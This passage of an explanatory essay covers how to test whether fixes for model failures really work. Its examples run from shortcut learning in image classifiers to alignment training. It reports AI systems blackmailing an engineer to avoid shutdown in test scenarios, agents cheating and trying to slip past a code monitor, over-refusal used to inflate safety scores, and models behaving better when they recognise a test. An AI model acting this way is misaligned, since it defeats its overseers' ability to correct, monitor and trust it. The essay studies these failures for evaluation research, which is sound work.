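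The original classifier has excellent average accuracy but fails on every picture where the animal and background don't match. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure and the cut-off team's failure on meadows, but not the blur team's failure on half-hidden cows, because nobody put those pictures in a separate group.

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can define groups that reveal it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that several standard methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts need group labels for training or validation. Without this or similar extra information, the paper adds, identifying the shortcut is impossible in general, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data but disagree about which feature will remain reliable. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, the data can't show whether "cow" refers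 to the animal or to the grass.

### When one shortcut replaces another

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which is known as the Whac-a-Mole effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes this effect as a puzzling consequence of fixes that cover only some of the shortcuts in the data.

An extended version of the cow classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose most of the cow photographs come from a farming agency and carry its logo, while most of the others don't. The original network adds or subtracts 1 for shape, 2 for grass and 0.5 for the logo. As long as grass separates most of the training pictures, giving the logo more weight does little to improve the network's performance on them. The background team then makes grass useless, and the logo's contribution rises to 1.5 during retraining.

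| Picture | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach, with logo | 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, no cow (wrong) | 1 + 0 + 1.5 = +2.5, cow |
| Cow on grass, without logo | 1 + 2 − 0.5 = +2.5, cow | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, no cow (wrong) |

If the beach pictures in the company's test also come from the agency, the repair will look completely successful, even though the classifier now fails on ordinary cows it used to recognise.

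This is consistent with the diagnosis about grass, since the network no longer responds to grass and that change corrected the beach pictures. But it doesn't show that the network now relies on the animal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, points out that the usual tests of fixes mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, without checking whether it uses features relevant to the task.

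*MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, hypothesizes that a weak shortcut may sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one, but says the effects of such interactions are still unknown. The 2024 survey says it is also unclear how well existing remedies work on models first trained on large general datasets and then fine-tuned. Most current language models are made this way.

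Researchers can check a fix by measuring how much the model relies on every suspected cue before and after it, not just the cue it addresses. They can edit a picture's background, watermark or other irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes. Generative models increasingly produce such edits, which makes broad checks easier. But *Peel, Don't Whack* warns that any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

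### Training on cases like the test

Safety training for language models has a similar coverage problem, because developers can't include every situation in which a model might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training for a failure called agentic misalignment. In the tests for it, a model works on its own in a fictional scenario and can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did so.

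The researchers diagnosed a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without software tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

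Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, where the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
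| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour removed only about a third of the failures, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on replies that also discussed the model's values removed most of the failures. Data in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice still did as well as the best test-like data, with about 1/28 as many tokens.

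The difference was bigger in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with a single starting model, because the released models differ in many other ways.

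Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful. If the score falls to zero while the wider problem remains, developers lose a warning sign. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training reasonable for a narrow problem, such as one way of getting around a model's refusals, but risky when the test stands for a much broader failure.

In a third approach, before fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on constitutional documents and then fine-tuning on good replies also improved the results of a shorter version of the audit. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model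 learns from rewards for its outputs.

These comparisons leave some doubt about why the better datasets worked. The advice data differed from the test-like data in its subject, but Claude had also rewritten every reply in it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Training on the advice data without this rewriting left the misalignment rate on the three tests at 19%, little better than with no training. Researchers could test whether it matters who faces the dilemma by rewriting the replies to the test-like dilemmas in the same way and then auditing both models.

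The stories need a control too. An early experiment tested them alone, but its baseline model was trained without any extra text, so the result can't separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of additional text. Training another model on an equal amount of unrelated fiction would separate the two. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

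A related experiment supports the idea that what a model reads before fine-tuning affects how the fine-tuning generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values and then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had read.

Poor generalisation remains a problem even at Anthropic, which developed these methods. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

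### Ten failures and their held-out tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made held-out testing part of the search for a fix. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score, and tried again. A method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

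For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, but it scores zero if the second benchmark doesn't improve. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

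The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones but use different scenarios, subjects or formats. For deception, the visible benchmarks tested whether a model lies under pressure, so a test in which someone instructs it to lie would not have qualified. This requirement is close to the definition of a held-out trigger. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the situations in two benchmarks to judge whether they shared a mechanism, and did not measure the computation inside the model.

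On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model. The researchers also ran conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the failure, and the selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The gains also appeared when they applied these methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Such transfer depended on having several visible benchmarks. When agents worked on jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's refusals) with only one visible benchmark, they improved that score but barely changed the others. For each of three such teams, the average change on three unseen benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

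A similar experiment on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, had a more mixed result. The method closed 70.9% of the gap on the visible benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, where the model works as an agent with tools. But it widened the gap by 11.9% on one test taken from an online game and closed only 2.0% on another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the fix was specific to the surface of one benchmark, though it also worked on the hidden one. The visible and hidden benchmarks may share a mechanism that the game doesn't, in which case the fix works beyond one dataset but not for prompt injection in general.

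In the experiments with a single benchmark, methods could also score well by making the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark of harmful requests, such methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check for over-refusal. Refusing too often resembles the cut-off team's solution, since the model gives one answer more often without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

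Methods with higher visible scores didn't always produce safer conversations. For two failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared methods from different points in the rankings, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

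The middle-ranked methods already achieved nearly all of the improvement. The visible benchmarks may not measure anything relevant beyond that point, or small models may be unable to become much safer with so little training. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A fix for one alignment failure can also make another worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that training a model to answer consistently can entrench misaligned tendencies it already has. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures in their later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This rule guards against a fix for one of the ten worsening another, but it doesn't cover failures that nobody measured.

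The agents did not have to diagnose anything, so good held-out results don't require a correct explanation of the failure. But the best method for reducing deception did use a targeted idea. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the first and correct the second, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. Retraining with unmatched prompts would show how much the matching contributed. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive training on other tasks.

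### Opponents who adapt

Even a held-out benchmark is a fixed set of inputs. Someone who wants a system to fail can study the fix and choose new inputs accordingly. The difference between the two kinds of test is the difference between an average and a minimum:

ordinary test: average of correct(x) over the test inputs

adaptive test: minimum of correct(x) over all permitted inputs

Here correct(x) is 1 if the model handles input x properly and 0 if it doesn't. A fix that reduces errors from one input in 100 to one in 10,000 raises the average of correct(x) from 0.99 to 0.9999. The minimum is still 0, and an opponent who can find the inputs that still cause errors will use only those.

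A test that Taori and colleagues ran on image classifiers illustrates why a fixed collection of hard cases isn't enough to check whether a repair holds. ImageNet-A contains photographs that one ResNet-50 network got wrong. Networks with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level, scores rose steeply with ordinary accuracy. A high score therefore shows that a network avoids many of ResNet-50's errors. A collection built from the new network's own errors could still be as hard for it as ImageNet-A is for ResNet-50.

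The other test used short sequences of video frames that look nearly the same to people. It scored each classifier on its worst answer among the neighbouring frames. Suppose a network fails on the seventh frame of a sequence, and after a fix it fails on the twelfth instead. A test that always uses the seventh frame would show accuracy on that sequence rising from 0% to 100%, while a test that uses the worst frame would show no improvement. Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues examined added no effective robustness on this test.

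The tester therefore needs to know how a defence works. Otherwise, they will probably repeat the inputs that broke the old system, find that they no longer work, and conclude that the system is safe. A tester who knows that the cut-off team only moved a threshold will look for pictures without cows that now score too high. The rules also have to specify what the opponent may change, just as the definition of robustness specifies a domain of permitted variations. Without such limits, no fix could pass, because an opponent could replace the whole picture.

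A diagnosis can be correct even if an attack on the repaired model succeeds. If a classifier repaired to stop relying on backgrounds fails on a new picture, researchers can swap the background again to check whether the classifier still relies on backgrounds or the attacker has found a different weakness.

Monitoring systems face the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a monitor to check the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agents used training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to get past the monitor, but none of the ten reached the top three in its ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would work against agents that try harder.

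## Errors in counting, sampling and scoring

Even a well-chosen test can give misleading results if researchers count, sample or score the answers badly. Most of these errors make a fix look better than it is, but a correct diagnosis can look wrong if researchers overlook how other parts of the model may compensate for the part they changed.

### Repairs and new errors

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A fix corrects 20% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones.

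| | Right after the fix | Wrong after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

If an intervention corrects 40 of a model's 200 wrong answers on a 1,000-question test but introduces 40 new errors, the model still answers 800 questions correctly. A team that retested only the 200 wrong answers would report the 40 repairs and miss the new errors. For this reason, the clinical steering experiments also counted the hazards that the model detected before each method was applied but missed afterward.

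The net repair rate is meant to cover both:

net repair rate = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers broken

Here it is 20% − 5% = +15 points, although accuracy hasn't changed. The problem is that the two shares have different denominators, 200 and 800. If A is the original accuracy, r the share of wrong answers corrected and d the share of right answers broken, then:

change in accuracy = r(1 − A) − dA

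In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0. Accuracy rises only if r/d is greater than A/(1 − A), which is 4 for a model with 80% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. The net repair rate can also understate a fix's benefit. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions right, and a fix corrects 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 30% of the right ones, the net repair rate is −20 points. But the fix corrects 80 answers and breaks 60, so accuracy rises by 2 points.

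Srivastava and Chiang (2026) used the net repair rate in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, a study of dialects. They trained Llama-2-7B further on German, Italian and Arabic text, either unaltered or with random changes such as misspellings. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden states for the standard language and tested them on dialects. The further training improved the average dialect score in 43 of 45 comparisons.

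The net repair rate was positive on every task except slot filling, where the model labels the details of a request, such as the time of an alarm. On that task the rate was negative for every kind of training, even though the scores rose, in German from 14.7 to as much as 18.7. Srivastava and Chiang explain that the rate gives every word equal weight, while the score depends on the balance between missed and false labels. The rate's unequal denominators may also contribute, because if the original model labelled fewer than half of the words correctly, the rate could be negative even when the number of correct words rose.

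They conclude from the positive rates on the other tasks that training corrected more errors than it caused, but the rates alone don't establish this. On Arabic topics, for example, the original accuracy was 73.9%, so r had to be at least 2.8 times d for accuracy not to fall. Accuracy did rise on that task, so the conclusion is correct in that case, but a table of counts would have shown it directly.

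A small net gain can hide much larger gains and losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and its successor, Qwen3-8B, the same 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer model was 2.8 points more accurate. It gave at least two more correct answers out of ten on 306 questions, and at least two fewer on 254. That threshold is lenient, because two models that each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would differ by that much about half the time. But the median difference among these questions was nine answers out of ten, so chance can't explain most of them.

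A repair can also raise scores only because the scoring software can now read the answers, as rescoring by content showed for the 18-word skill. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes nearly all of the variation in the apparent benefit of self-correction to answer format.

### Failures that would have disappeared anyway

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and researchers select the question because the model failed it once. If they ask it again without changing anything, the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly. Cases chosen for an unusually bad result tend to do better next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

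Real test sets mix such questions with harder ones. If a model answers 100 questions correctly 70% of the time and another 100 never, it will fail about 130 on the first run and get about 21 of those right on a second. A useless fix would therefore seem to repair 16% of the failures. The model will also get about 21 of its 70 earlier successes wrong, so accuracy on all 200 questions stays about the same. Researchers can avoid the error by testing the fix on every question, or by subtracting the recoveries seen when the model is rerun without the fix.

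In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm. When the arm seemed stuck, a small second network took over for 40 steps. The researchers ran each of 972 episodes per task with and without this correction, and ran the uncorrected model again as a control.

| Task | Failures that succeeded with correction | Failures that succeeded on a plain rerun | Change in overall success |
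|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 63.5% | 43.2% | +13.5 points |
| Rotate a QR code | 40.7% | 43.3% | +0.6 |
| Place an object on the left | 22.5% | 20.8% | +2.3 |
| Place an object on the right | 21.5% | 21.5% | −0.8 |

Only the result for the hammer task is clearly different from zero. Without the rerun, the correction would seem to rescue at least a fifth of the failures on every task. Even on the hammer task, about two thirds of the apparent rescues would probably have happened without the correction.

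The original success rate on the hammer task was 54.0%. The correction rescued 63.5% of the failed episodes but turned 29.1% of the successful ones into failures, so the success rate changed by 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points. A plain rerun rescued 43.2% of the failures and spoiled 36.8% of the successes, for a net change of 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 = 0. The gain therefore came partly from rescuing more failures than a rerun and partly from spoiling fewer successes.

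The gain was real but didn't require a trained network. Moving the arm back to an earlier position at a fixed time raised success by 15.3 points, with no detectable difference between this method and the trained network.

If a fix includes several attempts, the control needs the same number. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) made this comparison with three sizes of a code-writing model. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts. In one version it saw the failed program and the test results, and in another it received only the original task again. The table shows the share of 378 tasks solved.

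| Model size | No retry | Retries with test results | Retries from the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

For the smallest model, retrying with the failed program and its test results scored 6.1 points lower than making an equal number of fresh attempts, although the test results seem to add 12.2 points when the comparison is with no retry. Verma also found no significant advantage in showing the failed program with its real test results rather than with only a note that it was wrong. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. This agrees with Gumaan's finding that small models copy their failed calls.

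If a model always chooses its most probable token, rerunning it gives the same answer, so a rerun is useless as a control. The suitable control is then a random edit of the same size as the repair. Han and colleagues did not include this control in their repairs of reworded arithmetic problems.

Single runs are also unreliable for identifying which answers have changed. Cacioli compared two versions of Llama using one deterministic run of each and using ten random samples per question. The single runs indicated a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change in the repeated samples. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 changes found in the repeated samples. One remedy is to select the failures using one set of runs, then measure the failure rate before the fix using a fresh set of runs.

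### Training runs that differ by chance

The seed of a training run determines its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed can have nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual answers. McCoy and colleagues found in 2020 that such models can also generalise differently to unfamiliar data. Two models that seem equivalent on a standard test may therefore differ on the tests researchers use to judge a repair.

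Safety training varies in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for groups of five models that had the same fine-tuning but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A fix that did nothing could therefore appear to reduce harmfulness by 0.09 if the model with the fix happened to get the lower-scoring seed.

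Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3 = 4.2 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. With five seeds for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/5) × 3 = 1.9 points, and a 4-point difference would be reasonable evidence that the versions differ.

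*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that few researchers make such comparisons because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Three seeds are often too few. In the dialect study, models trained on misspelled text recognised the purpose of Italian requests with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for models trained on unaltered text. But the standard deviation across the three runs with misspelled text was 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to the choice of seeds.

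Regression to the mean can also occur between training runs, because models trained in the same way can fail on different inputs (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). If a team collects inputs that make one model fail and then trains a new model with a fix, some of those inputs will probably not make the new model fail, even if the fix does nothing. To measure this effect, the team can train a second new model without the fix and test it on the same inputs.

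### Choices made on the test data

A fix usually has settings, such as the component to edit, the strength of a steering vector or the threshold of an alarm. Choosing these on the test data inflates the result. Suppose a team tries 20 steering strengths, none of which has any effect, on 200 questions that the model gets right half the time. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of them will average about 6.6 points above the true accuracy, and this apparent gain will disappear on new questions.

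Sheng and colleagues' correction raised success by 6.9 points across the four tasks on 768 pairs of episodes from the development stage. They then froze the configuration and the rules for judging it, and the gain on 3,888 new pairs was 3.9 points. The drop could be due to chance alone, but the second figure is the better estimate either way.

How well a fix scores on a new test can depend on which parts of it the researchers freeze beforehand. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), interventions on multiple-choice questions achieved recovery scores of about 0.99 on held-out subjects when the researchers kept the chosen locations but refitted the strengths to the new data. When they froze the strengths too, the scores fell to about 0.02, so only the locations were reusable.

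A team can also inflate a result by choosing which cases count after seeing the results. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, although their first result was disappointing. They studied reading questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but sometimes got wrong when reworded. They copied one attention block's output at the last token from the original run into the reworded run. They measured how much this helped the right answer, and how much the reverse copy harmed it, compared with random edits of the same size.

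The first test used attention blocks chosen by their average effect on all rewordings, whether or not the model had failed on them. On held-out questions, the average effect was 0.02 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.10), and none of the three failures became a correct answer.

To find out why, they returned to the data they had used to choose the blocks. Some rewordings lower the model's preference for the right answer and others raise it, and copying the original state tends to undo both changes. For one block, the effect on correct answers was +0.38 where rewording had lowered the preference and −0.40 where it had raised it. The effect on the 11 actual failures was +1.18.

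The researchers found that last figure by searching data they had already examined, so reporting it as the result would have been a mistake. They wrote a new rule that chose the block by its effect on failures, and froze the rule before collecting 250 new questions. The edit corrected 13 of 27 new failures, while 108 random edits, four for each failure, corrected none. The edit's average effect over all rewordings of the new questions was again indistinguishable from zero.

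The new test is good evidence that this block can influence the failures, but the edit isn't a usable repair because it needs the model's run on the original question. Each type of rewording also had only 6 to 11 failures, fewer than the 20 that Hu and colleagues set as their minimum for interpretation.

Another of their experiments suggests that many of the failures depended on the order of the answer options. They presented the options in four orders and kept only questions whose original wording the model answered correctly in all four. Of the 32 rewordings that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one. These rewordings produced 37 failures in total, and the edit corrected 16 of them (43%). Switching to another randomly chosen order would have removed a failure about 89% of the time, if ties count as recoveries. A study that selected these failures and happened to reorder the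 options could therefore mistake the effect of reordering for a very successful fix.

### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer could partly compensate. Ablating a component that causes a failure may therefore leave much of the failure in place.

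Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the model's final hidden state to a standard size. Removing one contribution can therefore enlarge the others, even if no component takes over the removed head's role.

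In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a strong case of compensation between attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" when Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Three attention heads help to write the right name. Removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the three heads hardly matter.

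Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring each head's effect with and without the three main heads and looking for heads whose effect grew when the main heads were removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40. When they removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply. This test is useful when a repair has no effect, because it prevents the suspected backups from compensating.

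Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components thought to be backups that switch on when the main component is removed are counterweights, which oppose it even in the intact model. Suppose the main component adds 5 points to an answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever it adds. Together they contribute 5 − 2 = 3 points, so removing the main component lowers the score by 3 rather than 5. The counterweight still follows the same rule, but the amount it subtracts falls from 2 points to 0, which looks like a backup switching on.

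To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the main component's signal in four language models that judged whether statements were true. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to any weakening. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at intermediate strengths well. The researchers had selected the components because they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components.

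A counterweight reduces the measured effect of removing a faulty component, while a true backup can keep producing the failure. In either case, a failure that survives the ablation doesn't by itself refute the diagnosis. But if a team could attribute every null result to compensation, no experiment could count against its diagnosis. A team that claims compensation should identify the compensating components and show that the failure disappears when they can no longer respond.

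### When a model recognises the test

In safety evaluations from 2025 and 2026, some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a fix can improve the score just by making the model detect tests more often.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the scenarios that it treats as real and 2% of those that it treats as tests. A fix leaves both rates unchanged but raises the share of test scenarios that the model recognises from 30% to 80%:

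before: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

after: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The measured failure rate falls by more than half, although the model is just as likely as before to misbehave in real use. Training on scenarios like those in the test could plausibly have this effect, because it teaches the model what such scenarios look like. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved scores on similar tests but not in a broader audit. This could be because the model recognised the tests, or because it had learned good behaviour only in a narrow set of situations.

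Researchers can measure how often the model recognises the test before and after the fix, and compare its behaviour separately in recognised and unrecognised scenarios. In the example, the failure rate in each group would be the same before and after, which would show that the apparent improvement was not real. The comparison is less clear in practice because the fix changes which scenarios are in each group. Those that remain unrecognised may be unusually realistic or unusually easy.

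A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, just as the model in Google's training run used shortcuts that it didn't mention. Researchers can examine the effect of recognition more directly by finding a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use and subtracting it while the model runs, with random directions of equal strength as a control. If misbehaviour returns only when they subtract the chosen direction, recognition was probably suppressing it, unless that direction also represents something else, such as general caution. Scenarios taken from real use partly avoid this problem because they contain fewer artificial details that reveal a test.
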